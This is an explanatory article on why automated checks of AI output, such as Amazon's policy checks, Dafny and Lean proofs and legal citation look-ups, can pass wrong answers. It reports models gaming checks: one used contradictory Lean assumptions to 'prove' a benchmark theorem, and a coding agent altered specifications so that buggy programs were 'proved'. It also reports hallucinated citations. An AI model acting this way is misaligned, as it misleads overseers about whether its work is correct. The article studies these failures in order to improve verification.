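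A checker that never approves anything has perfect soundness. Soundness also depends heavily on how often the chatbot is right. If 99% of its answers are right, a checker that approves everything scores 99%. Even the refund checker in the first section, which let through 40% of the wrong answers, would score 96%.

Precision also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the benchmark's answers were wrong, which is a lot for a chatbot in use. If only 10% were wrong and the service made errors at the same rates, about 1 approval in 76 would be wrong instead of 1 in 18. But real mistakes may be harder to catch than the benchmark's. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanical edits may not resemble the errors language models make.

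An and colleagues chose soundness because customers whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, which precision does not measure. They acknowledge that soundness rewards a checker for abstaining, so they also report recall.

They also consider a false approval much worse than a deferral. A bank's chatbot that wrongly offers customers 0% interest can do a lot of damage, whereas an answer that fails the check can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a member of staff. These priorities are sensible for a bank. But a customer who receives an approved answer depends on the check's precision, the share of approved answers that are right, and the service approved only 11% of the answers in the test. The other 89% still have to be handled, which costs money.

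The comparison with model judges is less favorable to the service than the soundness column suggests. An and colleagues point out that the three judges made three times as many false approvals as the service, but the judges also approved more than twice as many right answers. Of the answers the judges approved, 7.6% were wrong, compared with 5.6% for the service. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, approved more than half of the right answers, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. The service's approvals included only 10 errors, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

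With one translation per answer, the service did about as well as the three judges. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and right ones from 317 to 169. On this benchmark, most of the service's advantage in soundness therefore comes from deferring more often rather than from the solver. LINC, an earlier research system, had a soundness of 99.9%, but it approved even fewer answers, only 76, and could not formalize 696 of the 1,689.

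Deferral is less of a problem if the chatbot can fix its answers. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses, using rules that people had corrected. They returned each rejected answer to a language model along with the service's explanation. After three rounds, the share of approved answers had risen from 9% to 46%. The service itself decided which revised answers to approve, so this does not show how many were right.

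A separate experiment is better evidence that the service seldom approves an unsupported answer after repeated revision. It included 14 questions that the source documents did not answer, so no answer should have been approved. After up to ten rounds of revision guided by the service, it had approved one answer. When three judges guided the revisions instead, they approved nine, and a single judge approved all 14.

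### An exception in an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues also used Ryanair's refund policy to examine what human correction adds. Near the beginning, the policy rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Much later, it lists exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board.

The model that translated the policy did not connect the two passages. It wrote one rule that denied a refund to everyone who missed a flight that operated, and another that granted one to anyone denied boarding. When a test question described a passenger who met both conditions, the rules contradicted each other. The chatbot correctly answered that the passenger was eligible, but the check returned the verdict "impossible".

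This failure was at least visible, because the service returned the two conflicting rules and a person could see that the first needed an exception. If the model had left out the exception altogether, the service would have marked the right answer "invalid" and cited the general rule as proof.

Some of the corrections depended on questions that the airline's policy did not settle. The policy offered a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but did not make clear whether passengers who traveled anyway could claim it. It was also vague about a death on the day of travel. A reviewer who chooses an interpretation is adding to the specification, so someone at the airline needs to confirm it.

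Correcting the rules took several hours of work. The researchers then compared the original and corrected rules on 62 test items, of which 44 were right answers. The corrected rules approved 20 right answers, up from 11, which raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, raising soundness from 96.8% to 100%.

The improvement in recall is large enough to take seriously, but the 100% means little because only 18 of the items were answers that the service should not have approved. A checker that wrongly approved one in ten such answers would still have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the items were new to them.

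### What a "valid" verdict leaves out

Even with correct rules, the service checks only what its variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy accepts late homework with a doctor's note but has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the models translate the part about having a note and leave out "fake". The solver may then find the claim valid.

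The service would probably flag the fake note by listing it among the premises it could not translate, and AWS tells developers to check that list even when the verdict is "valid". But a developer could easily miss this warning. When an exchange contains several claims, the service combines the findings by taking the worst verdict, and AWS's order of severity omits the finding for untranslated text. An application that reads only the combined verdict could therefore treat the student's claim as fully checked.

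The service reports its findings but doesn't block answers, so a developer must also write code that decides whether to send the answer, revise it, ask the customer for more information or bring in a person. Code that withholds only "invalid" answers would send the chatbot's reply about the park, because its verdict was "satisfiable".

Some developers use the service's rules to guide a model without having a solver check the finished answers against them. For example, in *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) had the service turn accounting requirements into rules, then put those rules in the instructions of an agent that answers financial questions. This raised the agent's factual correctness by 4.3 percentage points to 94.7%.

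Greenlight, a newer product that AWS announced in December 2026, applies automated reasoning to agents and does block actions that break a company's policies, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*. At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that small error rates add up when agents take many steps. He calculated that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*.

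The same arithmetic applies to checkers. An's benchmark recorded 10 false approvals in 1,689 decisions, so 99.4% of decisions were free of them. At that rate, the chance of at least one false approval in 100 independent decisions is about 45%. Greenlight may do better, and a real chatbot would offer fewer wrong answers to approve, but the risk would still grow with the number of decisions.

### Testing the rules and the translation

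Because errors can come from either the rules or the translation of an answer, AWS recommends two kinds of test. The first tests only the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* explains that the service generates scenarios the rules allow, and a person decides whether each should be possible. One scenario might be a full-time employee who is eligible for parental leave after three months. A reviewer who knows about the 12-month requirement would reject it, and so expose the missing rule without having to read a formula.

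The second kind of test is a question and answer with an expected verdict, which tests the whole process. It can reveal that the models turned "2 years" into two months. A generated scenario can't reveal this because its values are already expressed as variables. If a test fails, AWS advises developers to check the translation first, since rewording a variable's description is quicker and less risky than changing a rule.

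Writing these tests takes time, so the service can also generate them (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). Generated tests help find translation errors, but they don't independently check the rules if a model derives both from the same document. A model that overlooked the airline's exception when writing the rules might overlook it again when writing the tests.

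A separate quality report lists structural faults, such as conflicting rules and variables that no rule uses. It could have revealed the airline's contradiction before any customer asked about it. But it would not list a wrong rule that is consistent with all the others.

The service also produces a fidelity report, which compares the rules with the source document. It scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, each from 0 to 1. The report links each rule to the sentences that support it, so a human resources expert can check the rule without knowing logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (February 2026) announced these links. They make misreadings much easier to spot, but they cannot show that the document is out of date or that the company meant something else by it.

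### Translating a rule into English and back

Reading every rule is slow even with links. From one 274-page document, Amazon's service produced 1,467 rules. Researchers at Stanford looked for a way to find the doubtful ones automatically. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a language model translate each rule three times:

1. It translated the original legal text into a formula.
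2. Seeing only the formula, it wrote a new English version.
3. Seeing only the new English version, it wrote a second formula.

A solver then searched for any situation in which the two formulas would give different results. If none existed, the formulas were equivalent.

The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two formulas were equivalent for between 45% and 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When the formulas are not equivalent, at least one translation must have changed the rule's meaning.

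A match proves much less, because the test doesn't use the original text after the first translation. Suppose the model makes the same mistake as the programmer in the first section and counts the refund shop's 14-day limit from purchase instead of delivery. The new English version will say "purchase", and so will the second formula, so the two formulas will match even though both are wrong. If the second and third translations are accurate, the test passes however bad the first one was. Amrollahi and colleagues note the same weakness for a condition that the first translation drops.

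The test still has some value, because rules that are hard to translate once tend to be hard to translate again. To measure this, the researchers had a separate, small language model compare the original text with the new English version. After repairs, rules that failed the test were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to have changed in meaning as rules that passed. But by the same measure, about 16% of the rules that passed had also changed. These figures are rough because the small model is unreliable on legal text.

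When the two formulas differed, a model judged which translation had gone wrong first, then redid that one and any that came after it. With Claude doing every step, these repairs raised the share of matching traffic rules from 45% to 85%. In about three-quarters of the repair attempts, though, the model changed only the second or third translation, leaving the first formula, which a checker would use, unchanged. The rise therefore mostly reflects better translations of the existing formulas and gives little evidence of whether the formulas themselves improved.

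GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. On the wildlife rules, it picked the first translation 97% of the time, and its repairs brought the share of matches to 78%. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT did everything else, the share reached 95%. The model was instructed to examine the translations in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, GPT picked the first translation only 16% of the time.

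None of the repair methods worked on 26 of the rules. Many of these had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another value, and others needed a concept that was missing from the researchers' list of variables. The researchers also translated each rule separately, so their method could not have connected the airline's general rule with an exception elsewhere in the document.

The new English version may be more useful to a person than to the solver. Anyone who sees "within 14 days of purchase" beside the shop's original policy will notice the difference at once. Amazon's service similarly shows reviewers its rules in English. It uses fixed templates instead of a language model, which avoids another translation error.

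### Repairing rules until the tests pass

In June 2026 AWS added two tools that automate part of correcting policies, described in its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). One rewrites the descriptions of variables that the translating models interpret in different ways. The other changes the rules until the policy gives the expected verdicts on saved tests. A person must accept the changes before they take effect.

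The refinement post from AWS works through an example with four tests. A leave policy passes three but fails the fourth, wrongly approving leave for a part-time employee with eight months' service, because one rule grants leave to anyone who has worked for at least six months and no rule excludes part-time staff. The tool deletes the six-month rule and adds a rule that part-time staff are not eligible. All four tests then pass.

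But the deleted rule also applied to full-time staff. Unless another rule grants them leave, the solver can no longer prove that a full-time employee with eight months' service qualifies. A chatbot that correctly told such an employee "yes" would get the verdict "satisfiable" instead of "valid". In that case, none of the four tests can have covered this ordinary situation, because a test that did would have failed after the repair.

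A careful reader might question the deletion, which appears in the list of changes on the review screen. Yet AWS advises users to trust the test results over that list. This is good advice when a harmless-looking edit breaks a test, but here it would lead the user to accept the repair. AWS also warns in the post that making tests pass can make a rule less faithful to the source document, and recommends comparing the fidelity reports from before and after a change. A drop in the coverage or accuracy score might reveal the missing rule.

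A successful repair shows only that the new rules gave the expected verdicts on the saved tests. If the person who wrote a test misread the policy, the expected verdict may be wrong, and the tool may change a correct rule to match it. The new rules may also fail on other questions, so a developer needs to check them with tests the tool has not seen. A fix for one error can introduce another, as happened when the repaired coding tests rejected the original developers' correct patches.

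AWS suggests using the tool when a company revises its handbook, which would help prevent outdated facts. Someone still has to notice the revision and upload the new document, and may also have to publish a new version of the rules, because a chatbot set up to use a numbered version does not pick up later corrections to the draft. Until then, the service can validate an outdated answer because it follows from the old handbook.

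## Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

Unlike a software test, a proof can cover every possible input. A person or a language model writes a formal statement, such as that a sorting program always returns its list in order, and a proof of it. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof and has no bugs, the statement is true, so people can rely on a proof from a model they don't trust.

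The guarantee covers only the formal statement, though, and someone has to make sure that it says what people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives an example in the proof language Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers looks similar but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

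Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would probably find the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds, often more easily than it should.

### Verified programs with no stated requirement

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can add an `ensures` clause stating what must be true of a program's result, and the verifier tries to prove that the code always meets it. Without this clause, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the program eventually stops, but not whether its answer is right.

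Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single figure for "verified" programs mixes up three questions:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Is the proof tied to a stated requirement? In their test, at least one `ensures` clause must mention a requirement defined in a separate specification file.
3. Does that requirement match what the user wanted?

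In a reproduction of an earlier research system, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny code that a program then translated into Python. The model made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short programming exercises. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 attempts.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
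| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that refer to a separate requirement | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Specifications outside the 1.9% were not necessarily empty. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a clause such as `ensures r == 2 * x` can state a requirement in full, yet would fail their test because it does not refer to a separate file. The test would also pass a separate requirement that is true of every result. The 5.3% is firmer evidence, because the other 94.7% of accepted programs had no `ensures` clause at all. For those programs, the verifier had no general requirement to prove about the answer.

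The model was following its instructions. The example in its prompt listed some expected outputs instead of an `ensures` clause. Dafny assumes these outputs are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people report results rather than the system.

The programs also passed HumanEval's standard tests in 92.6% of attempts. But only 1,270 attempts passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed it. The 99.1% acceptance rate was therefore much higher than the share of correct programs.

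### A program that returns 0 as the largest number

Even a proof that refers to a separate requirement may establish very little. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. In simplified form, the specification and the program might look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, result) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums) returns (result)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
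{ result := 0; }
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 when it should return 7. The verifier accepts it because the specification requires only a non-negative result. The program also passes the second test, because its `ensures` clause refers to a separately defined requirement.

Running the specification on outputs that are known to be wrong exposes the problem. A method called Post2Exe, from the VeriContest benchmark of programs in the language Rust, turns the `ensures` clause into a small program that accepts or rejects a given output. A good specification should accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, four possible specifications give these verdicts:

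| Specification | 7 (right) | 0 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The result is in the list | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| No number in the list is larger than the result | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

If the developer had tried only the right output, 7, all four specifications would have looked fine. Trying only the wrong output 0 would have exposed the fault in the first specification but not those in the second and third. The choice of list also matters, because for −5 and −2 the first specification would reject the right answer, −2.

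Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, VCG, in which models write the specification, the code and the proof. VCG rejects any component whose proof does not refer to a separate requirement. They added this rule after finding that, in an early version, about 27% of the components the verifier had accepted had proofs with no such reference.

On MBPP-Rust, a set of Rust exercises, VCG fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts, and 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On one part of VeriContest, it verified 1,545 of 6,870 attempts, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that ran the tests or in the tests themselves could also have contributed. The study does not separate these causes, and since SWE-bench's tests had faults, these tests may have had some too.

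The researchers also ran VeriContest's full set of checks, including Post2Exe, on the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed all four checks. Two of the checks concern the specification. The other two concern the code and the proof, which had already passed the hidden tests and the verifier, so faulty specifications probably account for most of the failures. In those cases the code may well be correct, but the proof is poor evidence that it is.

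### Proving that buggy programs are correct

A model can also prove a claim about the wrong program. Developers write most software in languages without mature verifiers, such as Python, so a model has to translate the program into a language like Dafny first. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) tested this approach on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. When a coding agent handled the translation and the proof together, it "proved" 98% of the programs in each group.

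The verifier may have worked correctly. A sound verifier cannot prove a false claim, so the agent must have changed the code, the requirement or the assumptions when translating nearly all the buggy programs into Dafny.

Lahiri's remedy was to split the work into stages, keep the goal out of the translation stages, and check that the agent did not alter the translated program while looking for a proof. Before the system could call a program buggy, it also had to prove that the program failed on a particular input. It reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and about 118 of those verdicts were right. A model judge that only read each program and its requirement gave a verdict on all 206 and was right 72% of the time. The judge got about 30 more programs right but made nearly six times as many mistakes. Most of the staged system's remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about which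 inputs a program had to handle.

Models sometimes preserve the intended requirement but fail to produce a proof that a verifier accepts. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of what 303 C functions should do and had them add the annotations that the verifier needs. The models kept the intended requirements about 92% of the time, but the verifier accepted only 31.4% of the functions.

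### Faults in five Lean benchmarks

Theorem-proving benchmarks for language models pair each problem in ordinary language with a Lean version of it. The model writes a proof, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepts or rejects it. This avoids comparing an answer with a key, but someone still had to translate each problem into Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs to look for mistakes in five widely used benchmarks.

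The programs produced 4,833 findings, most of which are warnings rather than confirmed faults. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a careless division can change what a statement means. When one of the programs finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor cannot be zero, and it reports a finding if it fails. The warning may be false, because the problem may rule out zero in a way the program cannot recognize. Of 55 warnings the researchers labeled by hand, 13 were false alarms. The total also counts many problems more than once, because it covers 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, including seven versions of miniF2F.

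The programs certified 398 of the findings, for example by producing a counterexample to the statement or a contradiction among its assumptions. More than half of these came from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files declared 199 statements as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could cite one instead of proving anything. In the full version of FormalMath, the largest benchmark, the programs certified 141 issues among 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of the problems had a certified issue. The share of faulty statements is probably higher, because these programs cannot check whether a sensible-looking statement matches the original problem.

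Some faults make a problem easier. Contestants at the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad had to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but one Lean version of the problem leaves out the second part.

Other faults make a problem impossible. One problem asks on which day *t* the expression *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160, and the answer is 2. The Lean version declares *t* a natural number, and Lean's natural-number subtraction gives zero whenever the result would be negative. At *t* = 2, Lean therefore calculates 4 − 24 as 0 and the whole expression as 180, so the correct answer is unprovable.

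If the assumptions in a formal statement contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns an infinite word that repeats every *N* letters and no sooner. The Lean version assumed that the word does not repeat after any number of letters smaller than *N*, including zero. But shifting a word by zero letters always leaves it unchanged. A model used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. The kernel was right to accept the proof, and the benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

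Sometimes the original problem was wrong, so a faithful translation into Lean would reproduce the mistake. One problem in ProverBench gives a general formula for the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*, but two of the variables in the formula are swapped. The formula gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 5 as a solution, but the left side is then 28 and the right side is 40.

Experts can also misjudge these statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' first example of a missing condition is a textbook exercise about a finite-dimensional vector space. The Lean version leaves out "finite", and they say the theorem needs this condition to be true. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, so the Lean version is true and more general than the exercise.

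The audit also covered faults outside the statements. Before version 4.20.0, a bug could make Lean report success for a theorem that its kernel had never checked. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Statements can also become outdated when Lean's libraries change. Researchers who correct their own copies of a benchmark often don't record their changes, so two papers may report scores on different problems under the same benchmark name.

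To see how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements they had shown to be defective. Two models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores. A benchmark with some faults that lower scores and others that raise them can therefore have a plausible overall score despite many errors on individual problems.

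Language models can help find the mismatches that simpler programs miss, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real, so a person still has to check the reported faults. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) also used a model as an auditor, and suggested that it try definitions on special cases and attempt to prove or disprove special cases of each theorem. This resembles testing a specification on known outputs, and would have exposed the problem with zero in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

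### Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function takes complex numbers as inputs and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It contained 17 million lines of Lean.

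Nobody could read all of that, but anyone who trusts the checkers needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. It covers every complex number *s* and consists of three conditions and a conclusion:

| In Lean | In words |
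|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | If the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not a negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

The `n + 1` is there because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the list of exceptions begins at −2.

Mathematicians had examined this statement long before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, July 2025) describes it and the definitions it uses. The first version Loeffler announced did not exclude *s* = 1, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out a possible problem there. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The definition involves dividing by 1 − *s*, and because Lean treats division by zero as zero, the function gets an arbitrary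 value at 1. If that value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false, because 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part.

The value is actually about −0.977, so the omission was harmless. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) uses Lean to show that the statements with and without the exclusion are equivalent. It also removes the clause about negative even numbers, which makes the statement false at −2. Removing clauses one at a time is a good way to learn what each one does, and a developer could do the same with a policy.

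The reviewers then had to confirm that the 17 million lines proved this statement and not a different one with the same name. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independently written tools compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found an exact match. Sutherland checked that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a hidden change to a definition. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms.

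Several independent checkers accepted the proof itself. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people had used AI to help find a cluster of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers earlier in the year. A false proof is much less likely to get past several checkers than one, because it would have to exploit a bug in each. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

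The release included four more theorems, three of them about a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. The statements of those three were new, so they had not received the same scrutiny in advance. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to an explanation of why all five statements match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and its generalization. A much shorter proof followed on November 25, with the same statements but a different version of Mathlib. Some of the lower-level definitions differ between the two versions, and according to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that those definitions were equivalent.

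Few other statements are as easy to check. Xena discusses a proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the most complicated ones. Xena argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so a working proof is good evidence against that kind of mistake. But a definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

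Sometimes the formal statement is about a different result altogether. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, the Lean code covered only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that it did.

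In some ways, a business policy is harder to check than any of these, even though the mathematics is trivial. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so reviewers can call a formal version right or wrong. A company's policy may leave some cases undecided, as the airline's refund policy did. The hypothesis has also stayed the same since 1859, whereas the shop in the first section changed its refund period in June. Mathlib is public, and its users have proved many known facts about the zeta function from the same definition, so a serious error in that definition would probably have made one of those proofs fail. A refund rule that mistakenly counts from purchase instead of delivery has no such proofs to expose it, so the error may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

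## Checks that a cited court case exists

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. A program can catch most invented cases by looking up each one in a database. But the reader wants to know whether the case supports the lawyer's claim, and a case can pass this check without doing so, just as a valid proof can prove the wrong statement.

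### How a look-up works

American lawyers cite a case by its place in a printed series called a reporter. In "*Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644", the decision begins on page 644 of volume 576 of the United States Reports. Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free database of court decisions called CourtListener, offers a program that checks such citations. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, presented it as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal text. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes how it works:

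1. A program called Eyecite finds each combination of volume, reporter and page in the text.
2. It corrects variant abbreviations, such as "US" for "U.S."
3. The look-up program searches for the result among about 18.1 million citations.
4. It returns a status code for each citation, along with any decisions that match.

Code 200 means the program found the citation, 404 means it did not, and 300 means the citation matches several decisions. Code 400 means it does not recognize the reporter, as in "33 Umbrella 422". The program looks up at most 250 citations per request and returns 429 for the rest. If a developer treated only 404 as a failure, any citations after the 250th would pass unchecked. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found one brief with more than 1,000 citations.

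The program also skips statutes, law journals and any citation that lacks a volume or page number. In a 2025 Nevada case that Liu and colleagues describe, a person without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. The citation has no volume or page number, so the program would skip it and return no error.

### Four questions about one citation

A lawyer who sees a 200 might take it as the answer to any of four questions:

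- Does the case exist?
- Is it the case that the brief names?
- Is it still good law, meaning that no later decision has overruled it?
- Does it support the claim?

The look-up checks only whether the cited case exists. Free Law Project's documentation gives the example of a sentence saying that *Obergefell* (576 U.S. 644) established a right to same-sex marriage, for which the program returns 200, meaning it found the citation. If a chatbot wrote falsely that *Obergefell* rejected such a right, the program would still return 200, because it looks up only "576 U.S. 644". Like Amazon's "valid" verdict, the 200 result covers only the part of the text that the program can represent.

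To check the name, a developer has to add code that compares the cited name with the one in the record. A ChatGPT model that Liu and colleagues tested cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that citation is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The look-up would return a status of 200 and the record for *Malcolm*, so the check would miss the error without that comparison.

Checkers that compare case names can reject real cases. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's trial of a checker built on CourtListener, which required a cited name to be at least 80% similar to the name in the database. The checker caught every invented case in the *Mata* filing. It also marked a real case in the journalist's own brief as invalid, because the brief said "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice", and it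 scored the names as 71.7% similar. The journalist considered such false alarms acceptable, since they only prompt a lawyer to look again.

Checking whether a case is still good law requires reading later decisions, and American courts issue thousands a day. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) explains that commercial publishers employ large numbers of lawyers to record how each decision affects earlier cases, in an index called a citator. In *Our 2025 Director's Letter*, Free Law Project announced plans to launch a free citator, built with AI, in 2026. Any new decision can overrule an old case, so a citator that is no longer updated soon goes out of date.

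### Real cases that look invented

Free Law Project estimates that CourtListener contains more than 99.9% of the precedential decisions published in the United States. But when Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs, the database had no match for 2,854 (10.2%). Lawyers filed these briefs between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so very few of the missing cases can have been made up.

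The two figures are compatible because they count different things. Courts leave many decisions out of the printed reporters, and lawyers cite such decisions by a number from Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases. Most of the missing citations used these database numbers. In the LawSites trial, real cases with only a Westlaw number got the same "not found" message as cases the journalist had made up.

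The check can also fail on recent decisions. According to *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026), CourtListener collects new decisions from court websites almost immediately, but they have no volume or page number until the book is printed. The database got its older volumes from a Harvard scanning project that ends in 2018. Free Law Project is now scanning the later books itself, and by April 2026 it had scanned about 200,000 of the 2.5 million pages it wanted to finish by the fall. The check could therefore return a 404 for a real case from 2021 that a chatbot cited correctly.

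Suppose a brief contains 50 real citations and two invented ones, and the database lacks 10% of the real ones. The checker will fail to find seven, five of which are real. A "not found" result is therefore a reason to search elsewhere, but some language models treat it as proof that the case was invented. Liu and colleagues tested models on 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 65.9% of them invented. GPT-5 called 25% invented and confirmed another 40 citations by searching in other ways.

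People without a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis may have no way to check whether a cited case exists, and even subscribers can't always tell. McAlister's *Missing Decisions* found that significant numbers of federal appellate decisions are missing from the commercial databases too.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Even with these gaps, the companies that own the main commercial databases seemed well placed to reduce citation errors. Their AI research tools search for relevant documents and give them to a language model to use in its answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also claimed to avoid hallucinations, or false statements by a model, by relying on Westlaw's content.

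In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in the spring of 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them in advance so that they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4, and graded the answers by hand. Another person independently graded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade 85.4% of the time.

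The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They called an answer "misgrounded" if it was correct but cited the wrong source. In their example, an answer correctly states that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A check that only looks up whether the cited case exists would pass this answer, because *Miranda* is a real case.

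Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third, partly because its answers were the longest and so had more chances to be wrong. All three did better than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, Westlaw about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI about 20%.

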